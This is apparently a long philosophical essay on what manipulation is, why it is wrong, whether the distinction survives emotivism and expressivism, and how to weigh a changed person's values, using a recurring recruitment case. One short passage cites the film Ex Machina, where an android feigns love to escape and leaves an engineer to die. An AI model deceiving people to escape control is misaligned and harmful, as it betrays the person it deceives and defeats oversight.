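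The nagging child is still a problem, because he need not give his parents any false belief or misplaced feeling. Noggle's "mistake account", from his 2025 book *Manipulation*, is meant to cover him. On this account, a manipulator induces a mistake, either a faulty mental state or an akratic choice, meaning one that goes against the person's own better judgement. The parents make an akratic choice if they think buying the ice cream is a bad idea but buy it anyway. It is unsettled whether pressure always works this way. A tired parent may sensibly decide that a quiet afternoon is worth an ice cream, in which case the nagging has succeeded without causing a mistake.

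Other philosophers treat the pressure itself as manipulative. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that he needs it, but takes it because he finds it awkward to refuse. Most philosophers who discuss such pressure consider it only one form of manipulation, since neither the subliminal message nor the surgeon's wording pressures anyone. Ted's warning arguably does pressure him, because the government made every packet unpleasant to look at.

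We can use a person's own view of what would be bad for her to tell whether she is under pressure. Distinguishing unfair pressure from fair pressure is harder. In another of Barnhill's cases, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and Mike spends the weekend telling her that this was wrong and that she should give the money back. She feels guilty and returns it. The pressure might be just as strong as in the earlier case, but Barnhill does not call this manipulation, because Mike thinks that Janice ought to feel guilty about stealing.

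### Attention to reasons

Mike could have talked about the cost of the holiday, but he talked about fear because he expected it to work. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) thinks that what makes someone a manipulator is choosing means because they will get a person to believe, feel or want something, and not because they reveal reasons to her. Klenk compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. Klenk used to call this carelessness, but he now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the old word suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many of them plan very carefully.

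On this account, the same warning can be manipulative or not, depending on why the government chose it. If officials wanted to make the disease vivid to smokers who knew about it only in the abstract, they were trying to reveal a reason. If they tested fifty pictures and printed whichever cut sales most, without caring why it did, they were manipulating smokers. The same test applies to the surgeon's wording. Ted and the patient may therefore be unable to tell whether anyone has manipulated them.

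In *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator intentionally uses another person's capacity to act for reasons to undermine her efforts to respond to them well. She then fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. The surgeon's patient might be right to have the operation, but the surgeon has still manipulated him if she intended her wording to sway him instead of the odds. The subliminal message is an awkward case for Renzo because, if it makes viewers buy Coke without any deliberation, it seems to bypass their agency rather than exploit it.

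Both accounts rely on the notion of a reason, which philosophers use in several ways. A person's reasons might depend on what she wants and believes, on what is in her interest, or on what morality requires of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this ambiguity as a difficulty for accounts like Renzo's, which are hard to assess until we know which reasons they refer to.

### Manipulation without a definition

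Some philosophers have given up looking for a feature that all manipulation shares. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, Cohen (2025) says manipulation is essentially treating people as if they were machines, which he calls mechanification. But he regards this as a metaphor that fits some influences better than others, and he denies that any set of conditions is both necessary and sufficient for manipulation. There is no sharp boundary, but an influence more closely resembles the clearest examples of manipulation if it exploits psychological weaknesses, is not transparent, has effects that the target does not want, or departs from what people expect in the situation.

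The subliminal message comes close to the clearest examples, and the guilt trip has several of the features even if Janice sees through it. This flexibility lets Cohen avoid counterexamples, but his view may therefore not settle a dispute about the surgeon. His view is also not entirely neutral. Ana's earlier self did not want to come to love communal prayer, while her later self is glad of it, so whether the effect was "unwanted" depends on which self's wishes count.

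Most of the entries below are inferences from the definitions and not claims that their proponents make.

| Manipulation as | Subliminal message | Guilt trip | Smoking warning | "90 per cent survive" | What we must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | Not if Janice sees through it | No | Probably | What the person could notice |
| Trickery or mistake | Yes | Yes | Not if the fear is proportionate | If he misjudges the risk | Which beliefs, desires and feelings are faulty |
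| Pressure | No | Yes | Arguably | No | Which pressure is fair |
| Carelessness about reasons | Yes | Yes | Depends on the motive | Depends on the motive | What counts as a reason |
| Exploited agency | Perhaps not | Yes | Not if it helps Ted respond to reasons | If she means the wording to replace the odds | Which reasons the person has |
| Resemblance to clear cases | Very close | Fairly close | Distant | In between | Which effects are unwanted |

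### How a standard of benefit gets in

Barnhill compares two cases that involve almost the same method. A homeowner bakes cookies before showing her house so that the smell will make buyers more likely to bid. A bakery puts fresh cookies in an open window so that the smell will bring people in. Barnhill counts only the homeowner as manipulative, since a pleasant smell is an acceptable motive for buying cookies but a poor one for buying a house. To agree with her, we need a view about which considerations should count in a purchase.

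Barnhill includes the self-interest clause in her definition because she finds Noggle's 1996 account too broad. In one of her deliberately fictional cases, an adviser tells President George W. Bush that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected, and Bush approves torture and an invasion for that reason. His motives are far too self-interested to meet the ideal, but Barnhill thinks the adviser has only given him information and advice.

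Barnhill therefore considers adding that a manipulated person does not act in her own best interests. But this would exclude a case she regards as manipulation, in which a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine, even though taking it is good for him. So her definition covers lapses that "typically" do not serve the person's interests, as well as lapses that are unlikely to serve them in the case at hand. The nurse's flirting counts because it is usually a bad idea to let flirtation decide whether to take medicine.

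Almost everyone would agree that vanity and gullibility usually serve people badly. But Ana's colleagues and the community would probably disagree about whether deferring to a spiritual teacher usually does.

We often need a similar judgement to apply accounts that do not mention self-interest. If the member tells Ana, truthfully, that many people in her profession grow old alone, she may become frightened. Whether her fear is excessive depends partly on how likely she is to be alone, which we could investigate. It also depends on how bad that would be for her, which is a question about her good. The same question arises when we ask whether one of Ana's desires is faulty, unless we mean only that it conflicts with what she believes she has reason to want.

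Some of these judgements aren't about benefit. Janice's guilt about the embezzlement is appropriate because stealing is wrong, whether or not feeling guilty is good for her. But when someone influences another person's decision about their own life, many of the relevant reasons concern how well that life would go for them.

### A sincere zealot and a cynical truth-teller

Noggle tried to avoid these disputes by judging faults against the influencer's own ideals. Werner reports that Noggle rejected an objective standard because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance, and there may be no objective answer. He also rejected the target's ideals as the standard, because an influencer who did not know them could never tell whether he was manipulating the target. On Noggle's account, manipulation resembles lying, since a liar says what he himself believes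 to be false.

Whether someone has manipulated another person can depend on whether we judge by the influencer's own standard or an objective one. For example, a hypothetical zealot in Ana's community sincerely believes that everyone who dies outside it will suffer forever, and he describes the suffering until Ana is terrified. He thinks terror is the right response, so he has not manipulated her by his own standard, but he has by an objective standard if the danger isn't real.

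A cynic thinks the community is worthless but earns a fee for each recruit. He tells Ana, truthfully, that members nurse one another through long illnesses. He thinks this is a sentimental reason that should not persuade anyone to join, and he mentions it only because it will persuade her. He is manipulating her by his own standard, but if the care she would receive is a good reason to join, then by an objective standard he has told her something true and relevant.

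Werner argues that we cannot ignore whether the influencer's ideals have any merit. He describes a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group to make her afraid and unable to think clearly. The principal believes that this is how she ought to be. He also imagines Egon, who thinks that other people are in their ideal state whenever they serve his interests. If we judge manipulation by the influencer's own ideals, Egon can deceive and frighten people all his life for his own benefit without ever manipulating anyone.

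This seems a decisive objection to using the influencer's standard alone. But an objective standard alone would excuse the cynic, which also seems wrong. Klenk gives a similar example from *Othello*. Even if Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello could still complain that Iago's scheming had led him to believe it.

More plausibly, the two standards serve different purposes. The influencer's own standard is useful for deciding whether he acted in bad faith, and an objective one for deciding whether the other person needs protection from him. We can also mix them. Whether a factual claim is true does not depend on anyone's ideals, so we could judge beliefs objectively even if we had no objective standard for fear or longing. If the zealot told Ana that all former members die within a year, we could check that claim, but we could not check in the same way whether she ought to dread a life without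 God.

### Manipulation without intent

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, discuss an apology that the philosopher Marcia Baron finds strange, in which someone is sorry for manipulating a friend but says he did not realise he was doing it. The apology sounds odd because we usually think of manipulation as intentional. On Baron's view, though, it is enough that someone aims to get his way and is reckless about how he does it, even if he is unaware of having that aim. Kate Manne describes Joan, whose extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her make them feel guilty. Joan seems to be manipulating them, although she never consciously intends to.

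Software raises the same problem. A program might test many notifications on a platform's users and keep the ones that hold their attention longest. It could end up using messages we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. We could decide that manipulation requires no intention, or that the program manipulates only in a looser sense. We could also hold its designers responsible for taking too little care over how it would influence people, which fits Klenk's account well.

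Klenk also starts from the person influenced. He proposes that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the relevant way, whoever or whatever was the cause. His example is the film *Ex Machina*, in which an android feigns love for an engineer to get his help in escaping and then leaves him to die. We can say that the engineer was wronged without first settling what an android can intend. Klenk builds on Enoch's account of adaptive preferences, and like Enoch he needs a theory of justice, but not one of well-being.

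### Whether frames and nudges manipulate

Defenders of nudges sometimes argue that the surgeon cannot be manipulating her patient, because she has to use some wording or other. Even if she gives both figures, she has to give one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a crowded subway car in which passengers cannot help bumping into one another. One passenger deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing door to make him late for his interview. The fact that somebody was bound to bump the rival does not excuse this. Similarly, a patient will always hear the odds in some frame, but this does not permit the surgeon to choose the frame for its effect on him.

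It also doesn't show that she is manipulating him. Philosophers disagree about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative, and some think a manipulative nudge can still be justified. It seems more useful to ask whether the nudge would still work if it were explained. If the patient would still agree after the surgeon added that one patient in ten dies and explained why she had put survival first, her wording probably did little to undermine his judgement. If he would have refused, she got his consent by keeping him from considering something relevant. A diner who learns why the fruit is at the front of the cafeteria can still choose something else.

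### What makes manipulation wrong

If we defined manipulation as wrongful influence, calling an advertisement manipulative would not explain what is wrong with it. Most philosophers therefore prefer a definition that leaves open whether manipulation is wrong. Many also hold that manipulation is wrong pro tanto, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. For example, an interrogator might be right to manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Baron adds that some manipulation, such as misdirection in a game, is not wrong at all.

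Harm explains much of what is wrong with swindlers and abusive partners, but not what might be wrong with the nurse's flirting. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) argues more broadly from welfare that manipulation displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. If people usually know their own situation best, those who manipulate them will often make their lives worse, even with good intentions. This supports a general rule against manipulation but does not explain why a manipulator who happens to know better has done anything wrong.

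Sunstein also gives a Kantian argument, that manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy. In *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005), Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with why manipulation is wrong. She argues that a manipulator usually depends on the other person to make her own choice, so he has not taken that choice from her. She also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, since romance often involves a good deal of it and may even require it. A defender of the autonomy explanation can reply that someone who acts on false information is less able to achieve the ends she has chosen, which is a loss of one kind of autonomy. The defender can also say that the manipulation people welcome in romance is not the wrongful kind.

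Another explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that the manipulator treats a person as a thing. Claudia Mills says the manipulator uses reasons as "causal levers", and a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. Renzo develops the Kantian idea that we must not use people merely as means. He argues that manipulators make other people's reasoning serve the manipulators' own ends, which would explain why people feel that a manipulator has turned them against themselves. Cohen denies that manipulation is necessarily disrespectful, pointing to people who use non-rational influence to calm a nervous guest or smooth over an awkward moment. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he concludes that manipulation is not even pro tanto wrong, because no feature that would make it wrong is present in every case.

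In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, never simply because it is manipulation. This works well for the member who lied to Ana about her job, if she had a right not to be deceived by him. It is less clear which right Mike infringed when he made Janice feel guilty, especially if he really would have been afraid for her. Gibert could say that Janice had a right to decide about her holiday without her father using guilt to influence her. But that looks much like a right against manipulation, and Gibert needs rights that we have independent reason to accept.

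### The friend and the abusive partner

These explanations give different results for the woman who has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. Suppose her friend tells her that everyone who admired her for leaving will despise her if she returns. He knows he is exaggerating. She feels ashamed and stays away.

He made her safer, so harm cannot explain why it would have been better to sit with her that evening and remind her why she left. Autonomy does not easily explain it either, since she had freely decided to leave and he helped her keep to that decision. Defenders of the autonomy explanation can accept that he did nothing wrong. More plausibly, they can say that he undermined her autonomy that evening but protected it in the longer run. This explains why he was right on balance and still had reason to look for another way, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks we may never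 reduce a person's autonomy now to give her more of it later.

For Renzo, the friend has made her happiness his own end but has not treated her as free to decide whether and how to pursue her goals. For Gibert, the friend's exaggeration may have infringed her right not to be deceived. If the friend had used only shame that she already felt, Gibert would have to find another right that was infringed or conclude that the friend did not wrong her. Noggle could say that the friend induced one mistake, her excessive shame, to prevent the much worse mistake of returning against her own better judgement.

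None of this requires much of a theory of well-being, because the woman had already decided what she wanted. If she had instead thought it over calmly and decided to return, the friend could use the same words, but he could no longer claim to be supporting her decision. To defend him, we would have to argue that going back would be bad enough for her to justify overriding her decision. The danger of violence makes that easy to argue on almost any theory of well-being. If she were going back to a merely dull marriage, people would disagree about whether he had saved her from anything, even if they agreed that he had manipulated her.

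### How neutral a test of method can be

We can condemn some influence without taking any view of the good life. The cynic fails by his own standards, because he tries to influence Ana with something he considers no reason at all. We can also check whether what someone told her is true, and whether she gave in against her own better judgement. People with very different religious views could agree about all of this.

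Neutrality is harder to keep when the influencer is sincere and we have to decide whether the fear or longing he aroused was excessive, because we may be tempted to infer the excess from the choice that followed. Sarah Skwire accuses the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller of reasoning this way in *Phishing for Phools* (2015), which describes many sales practices as manipulative. She thinks they used that label because they considered the customers' choices irrational, and she sees in this a contempt for the decisions of poorer people. Whether or not she is right about them, anyone who infers manipulation from a bad choice has already used a standard of benefit, so he cannot cite the manipulation as evidence that the choice was bad.

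Alasdair MacIntyre doubts that manipulative influence can be distinguished from other influence without facts about value. Even if it can, the distinction does not settle whether Ana's life improved, because an honest member of the community and an honest colleague could both use legitimate means to persuade her towards opposite lives.

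## Whether the distinction survives if there are no facts about value

MacIntyre's doubt arises even when nobody lies. Suppose an honest member of the community tells Ana that a life of prayer would be better for her than her career, and an honest colleague tells her the opposite. If there is a truth about which life is better, each can try to show it to her, but if there isn't, it is harder to say what they are doing besides pushing her in different directions.

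### Emotivism

Emotivists hold that judgements of value express the speaker's attitudes and serve to change the hearer's, rather than state facts. The theory developed largely in response to G. E. Moore, who argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that goodness is a simple property, known by intuition and beyond the reach of science. Mahon, in *MacIntyre and the Emotivists*, traces the reply to C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards, who suggested in 1923 that "good" in Moore's sense refers to nothing and only conveys a feeling. A. J. Ayer later compared "Stealing money is wrong" to "Stealing money" followed by exclamation marks that show disapproval.

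Expressing an attitude differs from reporting one. If the member only reported that he approved of the community, Ana could not contradict him by disapproving of it. In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson paraphrased "This is good" roughly as "I do like this; do so as well", but thought the paraphrase too blunt, because people cannot like things on command. He wrote that ethical sentences work by suggestion and change people "in a much more subtle, less fully conscious way". This should worry anyone who defines manipulation as hidden influence.

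### MacIntyre's charge

In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre argues that emotivism leaves no room for honest persuasion about values. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Judgements of value only express the speaker's attitudes and work on the hearer's.
2. So no standard independent of people's attitudes makes one consideration a better reason than another for valuing something.
3. To deal with someone without manipulating her is to offer what one takes to be good reasons and let her assess them by such a standard.
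4. To use whatever considerations will in fact move her is to manipulate her.
5. Without independent standards, nobody who argues about values can do the former, so everyone does the latter.
6. So emotivism leaves no real difference between reasoning with people about values and manipulating them.

Alasdair MacIntyre writes that emotivism brings about "the obliteration of any genuine distinction" between manipulative and non-manipulative social relations (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*).

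MacIntyre rejects the first premise as an account of what moral words mean. A schoolmaster can vent his anger by shouting that seven times seven is forty-nine, but the sentence is still about arithmetic. MacIntyre does think that people now use moral language as if emotivism were true, perhaps without realising it, because they no longer share a view of what is good for human beings. Olszynka's *Some Problems of Alasdair MacIntyre's 'Emotivism Thesis'* quotes a passage in which MacIntyre describes a speaker who is sure he is appealing to impersonal criteria when he is really expressing his feelings in a manipulative way.

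His best illustration is Moore's own circle. Its members believed they were detecting goodness, but John Maynard Keynes recalled that victory went to those with "the greatest appearance of clear, undoubting conviction". According to Mahon, Keynes described Moore's gasps of incredulity, Lytton Strachey's grim silences and Lowes Dickinson's shrugs.

### Stevenson's two methods

Stevenson separates disagreement in belief from disagreement in interest, which he later called disagreement in attitude. In one of his examples, two people are deciding how to spend an evening. One wants to go to the cinema and mentions that Greta Garbo is in the film. The other wants to hear a symphony and mentions that Toscanini is conducting. Each hopes to change what the other wants, and these facts may well do so, since people's wants depend partly on what they believe. Many ethical arguments work the same way,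 so evidence can often settle them.

Evidence does not always resolve disagreements about value. Stevenson imagines a sympathetic man and a cold one who disagree about whether a public dole would be good, although they agree about all its consequences. He thinks no rational method could settle their dispute. But the sympathetic man might describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other comes to share his sympathy. Stevenson calls this method persuasive and sees no reason to scorn it, because people's personalities grow through such contact with others.

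An emotivist can therefore distinguish showing Ana the community's accounts from stirring her with its hymns, but this is not the distinction between legitimate influence and manipulation. A moving description of poverty may be legitimate, while the cynic who earned a fee for each recruit manipulated Ana with a true statement. Stevenson describes the reasons people give in ethical arguments as a means of "facilitating your influence". On his view, a speaker will mention other people's disapproval if he thinks it will work, and otherwise not. Choosing reasons this way is close to what MacIntyre means by manipulation.

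According to the New World Encyclopedia, R. M. Hare wrote *The Language of Morals* (1952) partly to defend rational moral argument against the "propaganda" he thought Stevenson encouraged. Hare held that anyone who makes a value judgement must be willing to apply it to every relevantly similar case. A member who tells Ana that she ought to hand over her savings must then accept that he ought to do so in her position. This requirement would expose many swindlers, but not a zealot who has already handed over his own savings. MacIntyre objects that, on Hare's view, justification still ends in a principle the person has simply chosen.

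A better reply to MacIntyre is to question his fifth premise. Suppose two emotivists talk to Ana. The first tells her only what he believes to be true, mentions only considerations that he himself gives weight to, and stops once she has thought it over and refused. The second tries one appeal after another until something works. Neither believes in independent standards of value, yet they behave differently and have different intentions. MacIntyre could say that the first emotivist is still wrong to call his considerations reasons. The emotivist can answer that treating something as a reason means giving it weight and wanting others to do the same, which does not commit him to using whatever works.

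### Gibbard on demands and browbeating

Allan Gibbard defends expressivism, a more developed descendant of emotivism. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he holds that to call an act or feeling rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. Morris (1993) quotes his view that people use conversation to work out "how to live" as well as what to believe. For Gibbard, someone who states a norm also demands that the hearer accept it. The demand can be legitimate if the speaker can explain why the hearer should trust his judgement, for instance because he knows more or has thought about the matter in better conditions. If the speaker has no such explanation and only keeps up the pressure, he is browbeating the hearer.

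On this view, the member could tell Ana that it makes sense to leave her career, and add that he once had a similar career and has lived in the community for ten years. She could ask how much he remembers of his old life and whether he has spoken to anyone who left. If he answers her questions and would defer to someone better placed to judge, he is not just wearing her down.

But people also need norms to decide who is well placed to judge. The member may say that ambition has blinded Ana, while Ana's colleague may say that years of communal life have blinded the member. Each can then regard their own demands as legitimate and the other's as browbeating. Gibbard has shown how someone without independent standards of value can draw the distinction, but not that everyone must draw it the same way.

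In *Communication for Expressivists*, Pérez Carballo and Santorio argue that people who discuss normative questions must presuppose a single standard on which their attitudes ought to converge. This would help explain why the member and the colleague argue with Ana instead of treating her as an obstacle to be moved. But people can presuppose such a standard even if none exists.

Gibbard's later theory treats normative judgements as plans, and it leaves room for some kinds of error. Kurth, in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, explains that on this theory someone can agree that another person's plan makes sense, because it follows the advice of someone the planner trusts, and still call it incorrect because the planner chose a bad adviser. A friend could say this about Ana's plan to join. If the adviser was bad because he lied about Ana's savings, the friend is relying on a fact that anyone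 can check, but if he was bad because he loved the wrong things, the friend is expressing a norm of her own. Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some problems for Gibbard's norm-expressivism*, suspects that Gibbard solves some of the problems with norm-expressivism only by in effect giving up expressivism.

### Condemning manipulation anyway

An expressivist can also condemn manipulation directly, because someone who holds a theory about what moral words do can still use those words. Stevenson gives the example of an arms manufacturer who calls war good to make people approve of it. He only describes this influence in his paper, but adds that he would be willing, at another time, to join a reader who wants to call it bad.

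MacIntyre might object that this gives us an attitude towards the distinction, not the distinction itself. That is partly right. The difference between telling Ana the truth and lying to her is a matter of fact, whatever the expressivist thinks of lying, just as holding an election differs from drawing lots whatever anyone thinks of democracy. The expressivist expresses an attitude when she says that the difference matters. If a liar doesn't care, she can oppose him and call him mistaken, but on her theory calling him mistaken also expresses her own norms. A realist would say that he is mistaken whatever norms anyone accepts.

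The reply works less well when the description of the method contains a value judgement, as when we call Ana's fear of growing old alone excessive. For the expressivist, that judgement expresses another attitude. The expressivist can still distinguish warranted from unwarranted fear, but someone with different attitudes may draw the line elsewhere without getting any fact wrong.

### Correction or corruption

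The colleague thinks the community is corrupting Ana, while the member thinks it is correcting her. Metaethical theories differ on what could make one of these views right.

A realist thinks that whether Ana's new values are better does not depend on what she or anyone else thinks. Her love of prayer might be a response to something really worth loving, or it might be a mistake that feels like a discovery. Realism gives the question "Was she corrupted?" the meaning that the two men probably intend, but realism does not settle the answer. Both men can be sincere, well informed and careful, and each can explain why the other fails to see what he sees. If their claims conflict, a realist can conclude that they are not both right, but Ana still needs to know which of them to believe.

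Moore's friends were realists about goodness, and according to Keynes they won arguments by force of personality. People can browbeat one another about value even if there are facts about it. Someone who is certain he knows the facts may even feel more entitled to do so.

Constructivists think there are truths about value, but that these depend on what follows from a person's own practical standpoint when she reflects properly. If Ana had always valued friendship above success, and the member made her notice how little time her career left for it, a constructivist could call her change a correction by her own standards, because it developed values she already had. If the community instead replaced everything she cared about, her standpoint after the change would differ from the one before, and whether the change was a correction may depend on which one we start from. Kantian constructivists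 such as Christine Korsgaard hope to avoid this problem by showing that some values follow from being an agent at all. Humean constructivists such as Sharon Street think nothing substantive follows from that alone.

Starting from a person's own concerns also affects what a constructivist can say to the person doing the influencing. *Subjectivism and moral authority*, an essay on LessWrong, discusses whether views that base a person's reasons on her own idealised concerns can capture morality's apparent authority. If a dishonest recruiter would not care about Ana even after ideal reflection, such a view might imply that he has no reason to stop lying to her, even though she has good reason to resist him.

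A relativist thinks that value judgements are true or false only relative to a standard, such as that of a community. Ana's move could then be an improvement by the community's standard and a decline by her profession's, and there would be no fact about which standard is correct. Stevenson objected to a simple version of this view, on which "good" means "desired by my community". On that version, the member and the colleague would each be talking only about what his own group desires, so they would not be contradicting each other, though they plainly think they are. The relativist can explain their quarrel by adopting the emotivist's account, on which they have conflicting attitudes and each wants Ana to share his.

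### From dispute to no fact

Disagreement about the standard of benefit does not by itself show that no standard is correct. In the nineteenth century, doctors disagreed about whether cholera spread through water, and some of them were right. An argument from disagreement to the absence of a fact needs another premise to connect the two.

The doctors disagreed even though there was a fact, so disagreement alone does not show that there is no fact. Ayer's argument, as Mahon explains it, relies on a more specific premise, that a statement can be true or false only if it is a tautology or an empirical hypothesis. Ayer saw no test that could decide between conflicting intuitions about value, so he concluded that people who express them are not stating genuine propositions. To apply this argument to Ana, we would have to show that the dispute would remain once all the evidence was in, and much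 of it might be resolved. Ayer's premise is also hard to defend, because it seems to be neither a tautology nor an empirical hypothesis itself.

J. L. Mackie offered a more cautious version in *Ethics* (1977). He argued that different ways of life explain moral disagreement better than different degrees of insight into objective values do. People seem to approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. If that is the best explanation, disagreement is some evidence against objective values. The strength of that evidence depends on how much disagreement would remain if people corrected their factual errors and set aside their own interests, which nobody has been able to observe.

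MacIntyre instead takes persistent disagreement to show that people have lost access to the answer about the best life for human beings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people can rationally determine what that life is, but modern societies have lost the shared understanding they would need to do so. Philosophers also disagree about whether there are facts about value. If disagreement were enough to show that there is no fact, there would be no fact about that question either, and the sceptic could not claim to be right.

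### What depends on metaethics

Whether there are facts about value does not affect whether the member told Ana the truth about her savings, whether he hid the rule about leaving, or whether she falsely believed that her employer was about to dismiss her. An emotivist can call these claims true or false as easily as a realist can. *Emotive Theory of Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that almost all emotivists allow that moral judgements have some descriptive content that can be true or false. When Ana says that the member cheated her, she is partly saying that he deceived her, and his letters may prove that he did. People who hold any of these theories can also support a rule against such deception, though they will disagree about what makes the rule right.

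Metaethics matters more once Ana has the facts and still loves communal prayer. If a parent says she is wrong to love it regardless of what anyone feels, that claim can be true only if realism is true. A constructivist would have to find an error within Ana's own standpoint, and a relativist would have to say by whose standard she is wrong. The theories also differ on whether it makes sense to keep looking for an answer. A realist can hold that the member and the colleague may both have missed something even after agreeing on every ordinary fact. For Stevenson, there may be nothing left to discover by then, and they can only try to change each other's attitudes or leave Ana alone.

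## Reaching a verdict when the standards disagree

The member and the colleague may never agree about which life is better for Ana, but people who advise her, or who make rules for her advisers, have to act in the meantime. They could give some weight to each of her selves' ratings and add them up. Or they could follow an agreement rule, and call a change an improvement only if it is better by every standard under consideration.

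### Weighing Ana's two selves

Ana's earlier self rated the career at 8 and the community at 3, while her later self rates them at 5 and 9. Suppose we score each life by the weighted average of its two ratings, giving the earlier rating a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and the later rating a weight of 1 − w.

Career: 8w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 3w

Community: 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

The career scores higher when w, the earlier self's weight, is more than 4/9. With equal weights it scores 6.5 to joining's 6, because joining loses five points for the earlier self and gains only four for the later self. Anyone who uses this calculation to argue that the member improved Ana's life must therefore give her later self more than 5/9 of the weight, and explain why.

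The calculation counts the later self's low opinion of the career. This is questionable, since Ana has that opinion only because she joined. If she had stayed and kept her values, she would never have lived through a career that she rated at 5.

### Pettigrew's rule

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes a rule that leaves such opinions out, meant for people whose choices may change their values. He compares a person to a corporation made up of her past, present and future selves, with her present self as its current chief executive. She evaluates each option by taking a weighted average of how highly the selves who would exist if she took it would each value the life it leads to. If she is unsure what will happen, she weights each possible result by its probability, using only her present beliefs. Her selves all want their beliefs to be true, so none can complain if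 she relies on the best evidence she has now, but a later self could complain if she relied only on her present values.

We can apply the rule to Ana if we assume that her values would not change in her career.

| | Earlier self's rating of this life | Later self's rating, having lived it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in her career | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Joins the community | 3 | 9 | 9 − 6w |

The career now wins whenever w is more than 1/6. If w is 1/3, for example, the simple calculation favours the community by 7 to 6, but Pettigrew's rule favours the career by 8 to 7.

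Pettigrew uses an example about taste to defend ignoring what a later self thinks of the option not taken. One pill comes with lemon sorbet and makes you love lemon sorbet, but love dark chocolate ice cream even more. Another comes with dark chocolate ice cream and makes you hate lemon sorbet, and hate the ice cream slightly less. After the first pill you would wish you had the ice cream instead, and after the second you would be glad you didn't have the sorbet. You should still take the first, because you would love what you were eating.

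The weighting rule also covers the man in Pettigrew's adoption example, who would approve of the adoption both before and after it but would end up in a life he rates very low. If his present self has weight w, adoption scores 128w + 12(1 − w) and remaining child-free scores 120, so adoption wins only if w is more than about 93 per cent.

### Who sets the weights

On Pettigrew's account, the person's present self sets the weights, guided by how closely she is connected to each of her other selves. In the Cardiff University blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes something like a moral duty to these other selves. Future selves must have some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves may deserve some if the present self has benefited from their sacrifices. Ana might owe something to her past self, the student who gave up her evenings to qualify for the career.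 Shared memories, beliefs and values also connect two selves.

Giving every self the same weight, which might seem fairer, would favour converting people while they are young, and many people would find that alarming. Suppose we count one self for each year of Ana's life from twenty to eighty, and her ratings change as soon as she joins the community. If she joins at twenty-five, five selves rate the community at 3 and fifty-five rate it at 9, for an average of 8.5, which is higher than the career's 8. If she joins at forty, the average is only 7.

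Pettigrew has a more general objection to equal weights, which he calls the Stoic objection. Imagine a woman with one past, one present and one future self, who rates life in her oppressive society at 2. Through activism she could improve it enough that all three selves would rate it at 4. Or she could learn to love the society as it is, so that her future self would rate it at 9. Learning to love it scores (2 + 2 + 9)/3, or about 4.3, while activism scores 4, so with equal weights she should make peace with the oppression. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. He proposes giving less weight to selves whose values are further from her present ones, at least on the matters relevant to the decision.

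If the weights are fixed, an influence could get a favorable verdict by producing stronger devotion, which is the self-confirmation objection. Suppose w is fixed at 1/4, so that Ana's later self has a weight of 3/4. If the community would lead her to rate its life at 9, joining scores 7.5 and she should stay in her career. If more intensive teaching would lead her to rate it at 10, joining scores 8.25 and she should join. Under Pettigrew's proposal, the more the teaching changed her values, the less weight her later self would have.

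But how close each self is to her present values depends on when she is asked. Before joining, Ana would give her future devout self a low weight. After ten years in the community, her values would be far from those of her earlier self. If she gave that self a weight of only 1/10, joining would score 8.4, and she would conclude that it had been the better choice. Pettigrew accepts that weights may change in this way. A person whose weights change can make a series of choices that is worse for her than another available series, but he denies that this makes her irrational. His view may satisfy someone making her own decisions, but an outsider who wants to know whether the member benefited Ana gets no single verdict from it, and would be taking a side if he picked the weights himself.

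### Whether the scales are comparable

In Ana's case, we assumed that a point means the same to both selves, but with real people we would have to find out whether it does. Economists can measure how strongly someone values an outcome by finding which gamble between the best and worst outcomes she considers exactly as good. But they have to choose which numbers to assign to the best and worst outcomes, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit assign different numbers to the freezing and boiling points of water. So a point might mean different things to two selves even if they use the same numbers.

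Suppose we subtract 3 from both of the later self's ratings, so that she rates the career at 2 and the community at 6, still a difference of four points. In the simple calculation, the career still wins when w is more than 4/9, because the subtraction lowers both lives' scores equally. But on Pettigrew's rule, joining now scores 6 − 3w, which is less than the career's 8 whatever the weight. The devout self exists only if Ana joins, so lowering her ratings affects only the score for joining. Pettigrew's rule therefore needs a common zero as well as a common size of point, while the simple calculation needs only the common size.

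We could give every self's worst outcome a 0 and her best a 1. Pettigrew rejects this because a man would then value his lemon ice cream more each time he imagined a worse torture. We could instead look for something that both selves value equally, such as eating chocolate ice cream. But how much a person values a future in which she eats it also depends on the rest of that future, including her job.

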